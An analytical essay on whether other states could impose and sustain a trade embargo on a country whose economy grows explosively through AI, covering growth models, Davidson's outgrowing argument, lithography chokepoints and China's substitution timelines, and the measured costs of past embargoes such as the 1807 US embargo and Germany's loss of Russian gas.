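# Would other states impose and sustain an embargo on a country whose economy is growing explosively through AI?

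## How one economy could outgrow the rest, and what an embargo on it would be

An embargo is a legal ban by one or more states on trading some or all goods with another state. States have mostly used embargoes to punish an invasion or a coup, or to keep weapons and technology from an enemy. Artificial intelligence (AI) might lead them to use embargoes for a new purpose, slowing down a country whose economy has started to grow so fast that it would soon dwarf all the others. This country, called the leader here, would most likely be the United States or China, which produce most of the strongest AI. Other states would have to decide whether to keep selling the leader what it needs and buying what it makes.

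States would face this choice only if growth reached rates that no large economy has ever sustained. Explosive growth means growth of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied that threshold to world output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count. At 30% a year, a single country's economy would double in a little over two and a half years and be about 51 times its original size after fifteen.

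### How output could buy more workers

Economies grow slowly today partly because people can build more machines but can't build more workers. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets much less than double the output. AI that could do most human work would remove that limit. The economy could spend its output on chips, data centres and robots that do the work of extra people, and their output would pay for more of them. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if the machines did no research.

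Research adds a second loop, since more AI researchers improve technology, which raises output from the same machines. New ideas get harder to find, which works against this. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is A × K^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital (AI workers included), and β measures how much output rises with capital. Growth keeps speeding up, even as ideas get harder to find, if β plus the return on research effort exceeds 1. Estimates for the US economy put that return at about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. This means that doubling every machine and every AI worker has to raise output by only about 60%.

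Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate growth with technology held fixed. They estimate that at 2023 hardware prices, an AI system able to replace one human worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output, which is an ordinary rate, would grow by more than 30% a year. The $15,000 figure is much less certain than the investment rate, because it assumes that AI software can match the efficiency of the human brain. They put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

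In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates growth using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If AI did all the labour and every industry kept its 2017 methods, the system could double its physical output about once a year. Most of the increase over today's growth would come from reinvesting more of that output. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, since an extra factory is useless without staff. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

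Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that new factories take time to build, and that the supply of high-precision reducers (the gearboxes in robot joints) currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output.

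Most economists do not expect explosive growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), and the median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, and the top of their typical range was 7%. Faster AI progress since then may not have changed these forecasts much, because Karger and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to what capable AI would do to the economy and much less to how soon it would arrive.

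In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. For growth that fast, AI would have to automate the whole economy quickly and automate research too. People would have to keep spending on the things AI makes, rather than on whatever still needs a human. Firms would need buyers, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do no great economic damage. Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, but they doubt that all these conditions will hold at once. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

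Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Binder counts steel, machines and kilowatt-hours and does not convert them into GDP, because the prices of mass-produced goods would collapse as output grew. If haircuts and childcare came to dominate spending, GDP might grow at 5% a year while factory output doubled every year or two. Other governments would probably worry more about factory output than GDP, because factories make arms. The leading country could therefore alarm its rivals even if its official growth figures were high but not explosive.

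### Davidson's outgrowing argument

Even if the economists are wrong and growth does explode, every country might grow together. Davidson examines whether one country could instead pull ahead in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A country that came to produce nearly everything might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others. It could do so without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm, though other states' nuclear weapons might still limit the value of that dominance.

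Under ordinary exponential growth this cannot happen. The US economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same rate it will be eight times the size in a hundred years. Davidson's argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, and the essay uses a simple equation for it:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is initial output, t is time in years, and k is a constant that measures how strongly output feeds back into more output. The growth rate at any moment is k times output at that moment, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

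Take two economies with outputs of 25 and 12.5, and set k at 0.002:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5% | 12.5 | 2.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 50 | 10% | 16.7 | 3.3% | 3 |
| 15 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 4% | 5 |
| 18 | 250 | 50% | 22.7 | 4.5% | 11 |

Neither country has harmed the other, and both have the same technology. The larger economy starts at twice the size of the smaller one and grows to 5 times its size after fifteen years and 11 times after eighteen, only because it started out bigger. In year 20 the equation makes the larger economy infinitely large, which is impossible, so it can describe the acceleration but not how it ends.

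In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson makes the same point without infinities. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both follow the same accelerating path, always 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will then be 128 times the size of its rival's and account for more than 99% of their combined output.

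### Trade and the 50% threshold

The argument so far treats each country as a closed economy. Once countries trade, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc, and the larger bloc grows faster. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while all the other countries traded with each other, they would form a bloc producing the other 75%. With the same k as before, and world output today set at 100, American output would grow from 25 to 33 in five years and the bloc's from 75 to 300. The American share would fall from a quarter to a tenth. A country in that position has little to bargain with, because the others do better without it than it does without them.

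The position reverses when the leader starts with more than half of the world economy. If the leader starts at 60 and the rest at 40, then after seven years without trade the leader is at 375 and the rest at 91. Such a country can outgrow the others without trading with them, and it can use that fact to get good terms for continuing to trade.

Davidson's case that the United States could go from 25% of world output to more than 50% rests mostly on the industrial revolution. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, an eightfold increase. The ratio of US output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, or about 72% of the world total. The same calculation takes China from about 20% to two thirds. One precedent is weak support for this, especially since Britain took four centuries and reached only 8%. Other countries would also be much more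 likely to notice such growth in a country that starts at 25% than in one that starts at 1%. Davidson adds that a bloc of the United States and its allies would have an easier route, because together they already produce more than half of world output.

In the essay, the leader decides whether to trade. In an embargo, the other states decide, but the arithmetic is the same. If the leader produces less than half of world output, an embargo that every other state joined and kept could leave it behind. If it produces more than half, an embargo could slow growth on both sides, but the leader would still stay ahead. The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the embargo starts and whether every other state joins. If the United States, with 25% of world output, kept trading with partners that produce another 30%, the embargoing states would be the smaller bloc.

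The 50% threshold also depends, as Davidson notes, on all countries getting the new AI at the same time. A leader with better AI would in effect have a higher k. In the equation, a country with 25% of world output and a k three times as high as everyone else's keeps pace with the other 75% combined, so a real leader might need much less than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

An economy needs particular goods, and no country makes them all. Davidson's main example is chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits on advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third everywhere, though this figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The leader would lose machines and materials, while other states would lose the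 leader's AI and any of each other's goods that depend on it. If output fell equally everywhere, a leader with more than 50% of world output would still have more than 50% afterwards. Davidson thinks it might accept the loss, or avoid most of it by cutting its ties gradually, but an embargo would make the break sudden.

### Copying, and Kokotajlo's condition

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. A leader has to invent things, while the countries behind it can copy them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI might strengthen this effect. An American company with abundant AI labour would also want factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. It could earn a great deal by telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but that would leave Germany with the robots. Davidson concludes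 that to outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would have to stop its own companies from making such deals, at a large cost to itself.

The US government currently leans towards selling technology abroad. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will separate rich nations from poor ones as the industrial revolution did, and it lists technology exports as one means to American dominance. Most economists seem to expect the gains to spread. According to the Chinese commentator 冷眸 (2026), in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, 54% of the 94 economists in a *Financial Times* survey thought that many or nearly all of the G20 economies would gain significantly from AI over the next decade.

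Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that copying would be far too slow. If AI lets the leader advance at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it is obsolete. Spying would mostly stop working too, because AI systems would hold the secrets and there would be few people left to recruit. Kokotajlo concludes that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world, which is a stronger claim than Davidson's. The country would need a sizeable head start ("years definitely, months maybe"), and other countries would have to neither attack it nor impose a "super strong" embargo or blockade. Kokotajlo adds that even an embargo might fail, depending on how much industry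 and raw material it takes to start a robot economy.

Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, since European firms could rent American or Chinese systems and use them to copy faster. Kokotajlo replied that systems six months behind would be hopelessly uncompetitive at those speeds. Davidson granted that this was "pretty plausible", unless the software race levelled off while factory construction still had many years to go.

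A lot depends on how fast the factories multiply, and Binder's figures favour Davidson here. A country with 1% of world output that doubled every year would need between six and seven years to match the rest of the world, even if the rest stood still. That is a long time for everyone else to go without comparable AI. The United States or China, starting from 20 or 25%, would need about two years. The claim therefore looks like a stretch to me for small economies but not for large ones.

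 Put plainly, a very small country would probably run out of time, while the United States or China might not.

### What would count as an embargo

An embargo works through the law of the state that imposes it. The Netherlands can forbid ASML to sell to the leader, but Dutch law can't stop a Brazilian ship from carrying ore there. A blockade uses armed force to stop goods from reaching or leaving a country, including goods from third states, so it confronts both the leader's navy and every neutral trader. Kokotajlo's condition joins the two with a slash, but they carry very different risks.

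The narrowest kind of embargo denies the leader certain inputs. It works best at a chokepoint, meaning an input that few suppliers make and that the buyer cannot soon replace. ASML's most advanced machines are the standard example, and robot gearboxes might be another if only a few countries made them. Such an embargo directly slows the leader's use of its output to make more chips and robots, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the leader finds a substitute. The United States and its allies already restrict chip sales to China in this way, so if China became the leader, part of the embargo would be in place from the start.

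States can also close their markets to the leader's products. This looks weaker against an explosively growing economy than against a normal exporter. In Binder's automated economy, most of the output is machinery, materials and energy used to build more capacity, so foreign customers matter less. They would matter early on, when the leader still had to earn the money for its imports. If followers catch up by copying, a country that bans the leader's products or AI services also gives up much of its chance to learn from them.

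Cutting all trade combines both measures and comes closest to the two-bloc split in Davidson's arithmetic. It also costs the embargoing states the most and requires the most states to take part.

### Who could impose one

The rival great power has the strongest motive for an embargo, because it has the most to lose from the leader's dominance. If the United States led, the rival would be China, and vice versa. Either could act alone, but neither has close to 75% of the world economy, so on Davidson's numbers neither could hold back the leader by size alone.

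Countries that control a chokepoint have far more leverage than their size would suggest. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Both governments have close ties to the United States, so they could plausibly join an embargo on China but would be much less likely to join one on the United States. America's rivals can hold chokepoints too. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets in electric motors, including those in robots.

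Exporters of raw materials, such as Australia, Chile and the Gulf states, have less leverage than a robot economy's demand for materials might suggest. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so the leader could pay several times the usual price for ore and hardly slow down. Exporters that refused to sell would give up a lot of money, and a single exporter that kept selling would make very large profits. Oil is the only resource that Binder expects to run truly short, but the leader could switch to solar and nuclear power and grow somewhat more slowly.

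The other countries, from Germany to India to Indonesia, have no single thing that the leader cannot do without, but they have markets, workers, existing factories and, together, a large part of world output. If one of them left an embargo, it would have little effect. But a leader that starts with 25% of world output needs partners to get past half, and most of the available partners are in this group.

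## What an embargo could achieve before the leader replaces what it lost

A government that bans trade with the leader gives up sales, imports or both, so it will want something in return. It might hope to stop the leader's growth, or only delay it. Or it might offer to keep trading in exchange for access to the leader's AI and guarantees about how the leader will behave.

To stop the leader, an embargo has to last until other countries have caught up, which might never happen. It also has to block every way of getting the missing input, and the hardest to block is the leader learning to make it. The Netherlands can keep ASML's machines out of a country, but it can't prevent people and AI systems there from working out how to build them.

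Delaying the leader requires much less, because the embargo has to hold only until the leader replaces what it lost. But the delay helps the other states only if they use the time to train comparable AI or build up their armed forces. If they did neither, they would face the same leader a year or two later and would also have lost the trade.

Other states can strike a bargain with the leader without imposing an embargo, as long as the leader believes they would impose one if it refused. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will seek control of scarce inputs, such as critical minerals or cheap energy for data centres, partly to deter others from cutting them off from frontier AI. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a preview of a paper based on interviews with former US and Dutch officials, also describes control of chokepoints as an increasingly dominant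 strategy. The states making the threat must also convince the leader that they will keep supplying it if it agrees, because a leader that expects to lose the input anyway has no reason to make concessions.

Access to the leader's AI is easier to bargain for than a guarantee of good behaviour, because the supplier can ship machines month by month and stop if the access stops. A guarantee has to hold even after the leader makes its own machines and the supplier can no longer threaten to withhold them. The leader could train its AI to refuse to attack other countries, but that would guarantee little unless outsiders could check the training and the leader could not undo it.

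### From the first signs to a replacement

An embargo takes time to start working. Other governments have to notice that the leader is speeding up and then agree on a ban, and the leader can use its stocks for a while after that. When those run out, its output falls or stops growing until it replaces the embargoed input. The embargoing states gain only during this period. If the leader needs three years to replace an input and holds six months' supply, the period lasts two and a half years.

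Governments might get plenty of warning if growth starts slowly, as Binder and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) both predict. *The industrial explosion* describes a faster start, in which AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robot factories begin copying themselves about once a year. If a country with a quarter of world output grew tenfold while output elsewhere stayed the same, it would have 77% of the total before robots had taken over the physical work.

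Official statistics might be slow to show any of this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators of AI-driven acceleration, leaves out productivity gains that standard accounts miss, because regular estimates of them are hard to find. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before GDP accelerates at all. Orders for chips and power equipment would probably be a better warning.

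One government can impose a ban quickly. Binder mentions that in 2026 the United States put temporary export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Several governments take longer to agree, as they did over controls on selling chipmaking machines to China. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that the United States pushed the Netherlands in 2019 to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the type that prints the most advanced chips. Several rounds of restrictions on the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines followed. Yet in 2026 China could still import one model of DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre chips, a generation that TSMC began producing in 2018.

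Stocks then delay the effect, especially if the leader saw the ban coming and bought ahead. China imported about 180 DUV lithography machines between 2021 and 2024. A factory has to stop when it runs out of fuel or chemicals, but it can keep using its existing machines for years if it can't buy more. A ban on new machines therefore limits how fast the leader can expand but doesn't reduce its current output, unless the embargoing states also withhold spare parts and repairs.

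Faster growth shortens the period in which an embargo is useful, because the leader is bigger when the embargo starts and replaces what it lost sooner. Parliaments and diplomats work at about the same pace however fast the leader grows, so a faster-growing leader gets bigger before they act. Suppose the other governments need two years to notice and decide. If the leader starts with 25% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world doubles its output every two years, the leader will have 40% by then. If both grow twice as fast, the leader will have 57%, which is already past the 50% mark in Davidson's argument.

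The AI that drives the growth also helps the leader replace what the embargo cuts off. Davidson points out in the Forethought essay that lost output would matter less too, because an economy that doubles every year, let alone every week, soon makes it up. But growth would make the leader's stockpiles run out slightly sooner. A year's supply at today's rate of use lasts about nine months if use doubles every year.

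### A one-year halt, worked through

In the slower of those two cases, the leader's output after t years is 25 × 2^t and everyone else's is 75 × 2^(t/2). The two are equal when 2^(t/2) = 3, which is after about 3.2 years, with each side producing 225.

If an embargo stops the leader's growth for one year and doesn't affect other countries, the leader passes half of world output after about 5.2 years, two years later than it would have without the embargo. The second year of delay is the time the leader needs to make up for the other countries' growth during the embargo. If the embargo also stops their growth for that year, the leader passes half after about 4.2 years, a delay of only one year.

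With these growth rates, a halt of h years for the leader and r years for the rest moves the date back by 2h − r years:

| Leader stands still for | Rest stand still for | Leader passes half after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 0 years | 5.2 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 4.2 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 3 years | 0 years | 9.2 years |
| 3 years | 1 year | 8.2 years |

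An embargo achieves nothing if the rest of the world loses two years of growth for every year the leader loses. The halt can begin at any time before the leader passes half without changing these dates.

The example leaves out where the rest of the world's growth comes from, and this could reverse the result. Economies that double every two years must be using advanced AI, and much of it might be the leader's. Suppose the leader responds to the embargo by cutting off their access, and their growth drops to 3% a year. The leader then passes half of world output after 2.7 years, which is earlier than with no embargo, even though its own economy doesn't grow for one of those years.

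The example also assumes that all the other countries join the embargo as one bloc, and that losing a few inputs stops the leader's growth completely. The leader would probably slow down rather than stop. Its existing chips would still be running, so its AI research could continue during the halt, and it might grow faster afterwards than it did before. On the other hand, the example keeps growth rates constant. If growth speeds up with size, as in Davidson's equation, a halt does more damage, because the other countries' growth speeds up in the meantime while the leader's does not.

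### How long China would need at today's pace

What an embargo could achieve depends most on how long the leader takes to replace what it lost. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and three co-authors accept that Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply it. But they expect superpowers to build domestic supply chains "in a handful of years".

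China's experience with lithography suggests that this is too short, at least without much stronger AI. China has had no access to new EUV machines since 2019 and still hasn't made a working chip with a machine of its own. It has a prototype, which includes components from older ASML machines. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), the government wants functional chips from it by 2028, but 2030 is more realistic. Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines.

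China would not replace ASML just by making a few working chips. AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate when China could use its own EUV machines for large-scale commercial production. It judges China's 2025 prototype to be about level with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC made 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those shipments, so at the same pace China would get there between 2037 and 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of each effort, gives 2038 to 2044. For DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips, the forecasts cluster around 2035.

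ASML is the only precedent, so these dates are rough. China also knows which approaches worked for ASML, and it can hire ASML's former employees and take apart the machines it already owns. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully home-made DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. The EUV prediction is weaker than it sounds, since ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years.

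News since then is mixed on how soon China could replace the chipmaking tools it can't import. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. That is earlier than many outsiders expected, but the machines need more testing, and China had been importing about 45 a year. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that a Chinese startup promises a commercial EUV light source within three to five years, but that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies to lift their restrictions.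 That would make sense, because an embargo looks less worthwhile if the target seems close to replacing what it lost.

A stricter embargo might also lead China to replace foreign lithography machines sooner. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic machines because ASML's are better, so domestic toolmakers get little of the factory experience they need. AI Futures Project notes that Chinese makers of etching and cleaning tools have had unusually high sales as chipmakers responded to export controls. If China could buy no foreign lithography machines, its chipmakers would have to use domestic ones, however bad they were at first.

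### How much faster a leader with much better AI could be

All those dates are based on roughly today's pace of research, but a leader growing explosively through AI would have far more capable AI than today's. AI Futures Project expects AI to help with simulation and to extract more information from each experiment, but it calls the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, output of advanced chips would grow by only about 17 or 18% a year over the next two to three years, up from 14%. The writer, a Samsung engineer who builds AI models for a chip factory, admits that this figure is a guess. The physical work would still be slow. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and assembling and setting up an EUV machine takes seven to nine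 months. The factory then needs another year or two of trial production before enough of its chips work, and a single batch of wafers can take months to process. AI that could redesign the machines and factories might avoid some of these waits, but it would still have to test its designs on real wafers.

In their exchange over copying, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how quickly a company with superintelligent AI could replace ASML's machines. Kokotajlo thought that if ASML refused to cooperate, the company could steal its data, or pay ASML's suppliers enormous sums and build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson called ASML one of the trickiest cases for the leader, because much of ASML's knowledge is on computers with no internet connection or in people's heads, and its factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. He thought even a far more efficient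 builder would need "many months".

Six months is hard to believe for anything like today's machines, because people now need longer than that just to assemble and install one whose design they already know. Kokotajlo must be assuming that superintelligence would transform manufacturing as well as design. That is possible, but Kokotajlo's own forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, stresses how much of this work depends on physical experiments. An embargo that included Germany would also block part of Kokotajlo's plan, because the leader couldn't legally buy from Zeiss or Trumpf, the German companies that supply ASML's optics and lasers.

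A leader with much better AI than today's but fairly ordinary factories seems most likely to need one to five years to replace what it lost. "A handful of years" would then be about right for such a leader, though it is too short for China at its present pace. The range is a judgement and could easily be too low or too high.

Most of this evidence concerns an embargo on China. If the United States were the leader and lost access to ASML, it would start from a better position than China. Intel has experience with EUV machines, and Cymer, which developed ASML's light source, is based in California. AI Futures Project describes two American companies, xLight and Substrate, working on alternative light sources or machines, though both efforts are at an early stage.

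Davidson added that if another country or company will have equally good AI in six months, ASML can turn the leader down and work with the runner-up instead. The leader might then offer good terms, because ASML's refusal would slow the leader's growth and help its closest competitor. If no competitor is close, or the leader can sabotage the ones that are, ASML has no other partner to choose and the leader can offer much less.

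## What an embargo costs the states that impose it

A government that could slow the leader by a few years would also weigh that delay against the harm to its own economy. It would lose the benefit of the trade it banned. It might also lose years of fast growth, if the leader's technology would otherwise have reached it. Some of its firms and regions would lose far more than the rest of the country and would fight the ban.

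### The lost trade

Economists usually start with a formula from Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*. They showed that several standard models, which disagree about why countries trade, all agree on how much real income a country would lose if it stopped trading altogether:

Loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of the country's spending that goes on domestic goods, and ε is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers turn away from imports as they get more expensive. If ε is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of trading cuts imports by about 5% relative to domestic goods. (Arkolakis and his co-authors write ε as a negative number, so their formula has an extra minus sign.) A country with λ = 0.8 and ε = 5 would lose about 4.4% of its income. Their paper puts the loss for the United States in 2000, which spent 7% on imports, at between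 0.7 and 1.4%.

The losses are small because the formula treats home goods as fairly good replacements for foreign ones. If buyers switch readily when prices change, they can't have been gaining much from the imports.

An embargo on one country should cost even less, because all the others keep selling. In the simplest of these models, a state that stops buying from a leader that supplied 5% of everything it bought loses 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1%, provided other suppliers don't raise their prices. But an explosively growing leader would sell more every year, so by this measure an embargo would cost more the longer states waited to impose it. Once the leader supplied 30% of what the state bought, the same ban would cost about 7%.

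The formula understates the loss when an input is hard to replace. An ε of 5 is an average over goods like shirts and cars, which many countries make, but there may be no domestic substitute for the leader's best AI at any price. With an ε of 1, ending all trade would cost the country in the example 20% instead of 4.4%. Levchenko and Zhang find that formulas lumping all industries together understate the gains from trade, and understate them more for countries whose industries differ more in productivity.

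Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, show how much depends on whether replacing an input is very hard or impossible. (Moll is one of the two economists who bet against explosive growth.) Their example is natural gas in Germany. If all other inputs stay the same and output starts at 1, their equation becomes:

Y = [α × g^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ−1))

In this equation, g is the fraction of the gas that remains, α is gas's share of costs (about 1%), and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace gas with other inputs. If σ is zero, losing 20% of the gas means losing 20% of output, because a fifth of the workers and machines sit idle. If σ is 0.05, which is still very low, the loss is only 2.7%.

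But the loss rises steeply as the cut gets deeper. With σ still at 0.05, losing half the gas would reduce output by about 36%, and losing all of it would stop production. An embargo would therefore hurt the states imposing it much less if the leader supplied a fifth of some vital input than if it were the only supplier.

### What past cut-offs cost

In December 1807, Congress nearly ended American foreign trade by banning American ships from sailing to foreign ports, mainly to put pressure on Britain. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to estimate the cost. The prices of the main export crops fell by about 27%, and import prices rose by about a third. Irwin valued the trade of 1807 at these embargo prices, then subtracted the tariffs the government still collected and an allowance for Americans making and buying other things instead. The estimated loss was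 about $33 million, or 5% of national output, with a range of 4.2 to 5.5%. An earlier draft of the paper, Irwin (2001), put the loss at 8%.

This is a rough test of the trade formula. Imports were about 12.5% of national output in 1807, so with an ε of 5 the formula gives a loss of 2.6% for ending all trade. Irwin's estimate is about twice that, even though some trade continued. Part of the reason is that the embargo lasted only 14 months. American workshops could make more cloth and glass, but East Coast farmers couldn't grow coffee or tea.

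The German case is more recent, and economists forecast the cost in advance. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, estimated what Germany would lose if it stopped importing Russian energy. Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas. The economists assumed that Germany would replace some of it by buying from other suppliers and burning coal instead of gas in power stations, leaving it with 30% less gas. A detailed model of 30 industries in 40 countries gave a loss of 0.2 to 0.3% of GDP. A simpler calculation, which assumed gas was harder to replace than most studies suggest, gave 2.2%. To be cautious, they reported a range of 0.5 to 3%.

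Moll and his co-authors describe a shortcut that gives a similar answer. They estimate the loss by multiplying the size of the cut (in logarithms) by the average of the input's share of national spending before and after the cut. If gas imports fall by 30% and the price rises enough to raise their share of spending from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss is about 1%.

Other forecasts of the loss were much higher. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, forecast a loss of 5.1%, and studies financed by unions and business groups forecast losses of 6% to 12.7%.

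Germany never imposed the embargo on Russian gas, but Russia's own cutoff showed what the effects might have been. Russia reduced deliveries from June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germans used about 20% less gas than in earlier years. GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output of chemicals and glass fell by as much as 20%. The damage didn't spread down the supply chain, because firms could import products that take a lot of gas to make. The chemicals company BASF, for example, moved ammonia production to its American plant and shipped the ammonia to Germany.

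Nobody can observe what German GDP would have been without the cut-off. Moll and colleagues were also partly assessing their own forecast, since Moll and Schularick had helped to write it. The whole energy crisis, including price rises before the cut-off, may have cost Germany about 4% of GDP in a year, and real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950. The 12% forecasts still look wrong, because they could be right only if the German economy had been on course to grow by about 12% in a year.

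An embargo on the leader could cost more than Germany's loss of Russian gas. Germany got through largely because Norway, the United States and others sold it gas. Russia also accounted for only 2.3% of Germany's total trade, and the United States or China would be a far bigger partner to lose. If the leader were the only maker of the best AI or robots, states could not buy them elsewhere. But a state that acted early would not yet depend on those products. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that forecasts like these assume governments let prices rise so that people have a reason to use less. A government that froze prices could make the loss worse.

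### How acting together changes the bill

*Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) examined the sanctions that Western states and their partners imposed on Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014. It estimated from trade data how much the sanctions raised the cost of trading in each industry, then used those estimates in a model of world trade to compare each state's losses from acting alone with its losses from acting alongside the others.

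In the Russian case, the average state lost slightly less of its real income if others joined in (0.120%) than if it acted alone (0.125%). With fewer buyers left, Russian firms had to lower their prices, which made the remaining trade cheaper for everyone. In the Iranian case, acting together raised the average loss from 0.020% to 0.023%. The coalition had banned Iranian oil outright, so its members gained nothing from cheaper Iranian oil and had to bid against each other for oil from other countries. Norway, which sells oil, gained overall.

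A complete ban on the leader's goods would probably look more like the Iranian case, with every member trying to buy the same replacements at once.

The average losses are tiny because the sanctions were partial and neither target was a large part of the world economy. Losses also varied widely between countries. Lithuania, Estonia, Ukraine, Latvia and Georgia lost the most from the sanctions on Russia, while Greece, South Korea and Turkey lost the most from those on Iran. Russia's small neighbours lost a lot but did it little harm. *Economists reveal the costs of sanctions* (2024), a summary of the published version of this research, reports that transfers of $591 million for Iran and $4.8 billion for Russia would have evened out the burden. A coalition that includes the United States could easily raise such sums. A coalition against a leading United States would have to find the money elsewhere,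 and would probably need much more.

### Growth that never arrives

An embargo costs the states that impose it some income each year in lost trade, and it also lowers their growth rate by cutting them off from the leader's technology, a loss that compounds. Suppose a state could grow 15% a year with the leader's AI and robots, half the leader's rate, but only 3% without them. After five years of embargo, its economy would be 1.16 times its present size (1.03^5) instead of 2.01 times (1.15^5), or about 42% smaller.

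The size of this cost depends heavily on how much growth the leader's technology would have brought. The table shows how much poorer the state would be if it grew at 3% under the embargo:

| Growth with the leader's technology | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% | 28% |
| 15% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| 30% | 21% | 37% | 69% |

In the 15% case, the state loses output over the five years equal to about 2.3 times what it produces in a year today. A trade loss of 4.4% a year over the same period adds up to about a quarter of a year's output. If the fast growth was available to the state, giving it up costs nearly ten times as much as giving up the trade.

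Some of this loss might be temporary. A state that left the embargo after two years and then grew at 15% would stay 20% behind where it could have been. If it could instead install everything others had adopted in the meantime all at once, it would catch up and lose only the output of the years in between. A poor country might also lose little at first, because it would have got the technology late anyway. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and a robot saves less money where wages are low.

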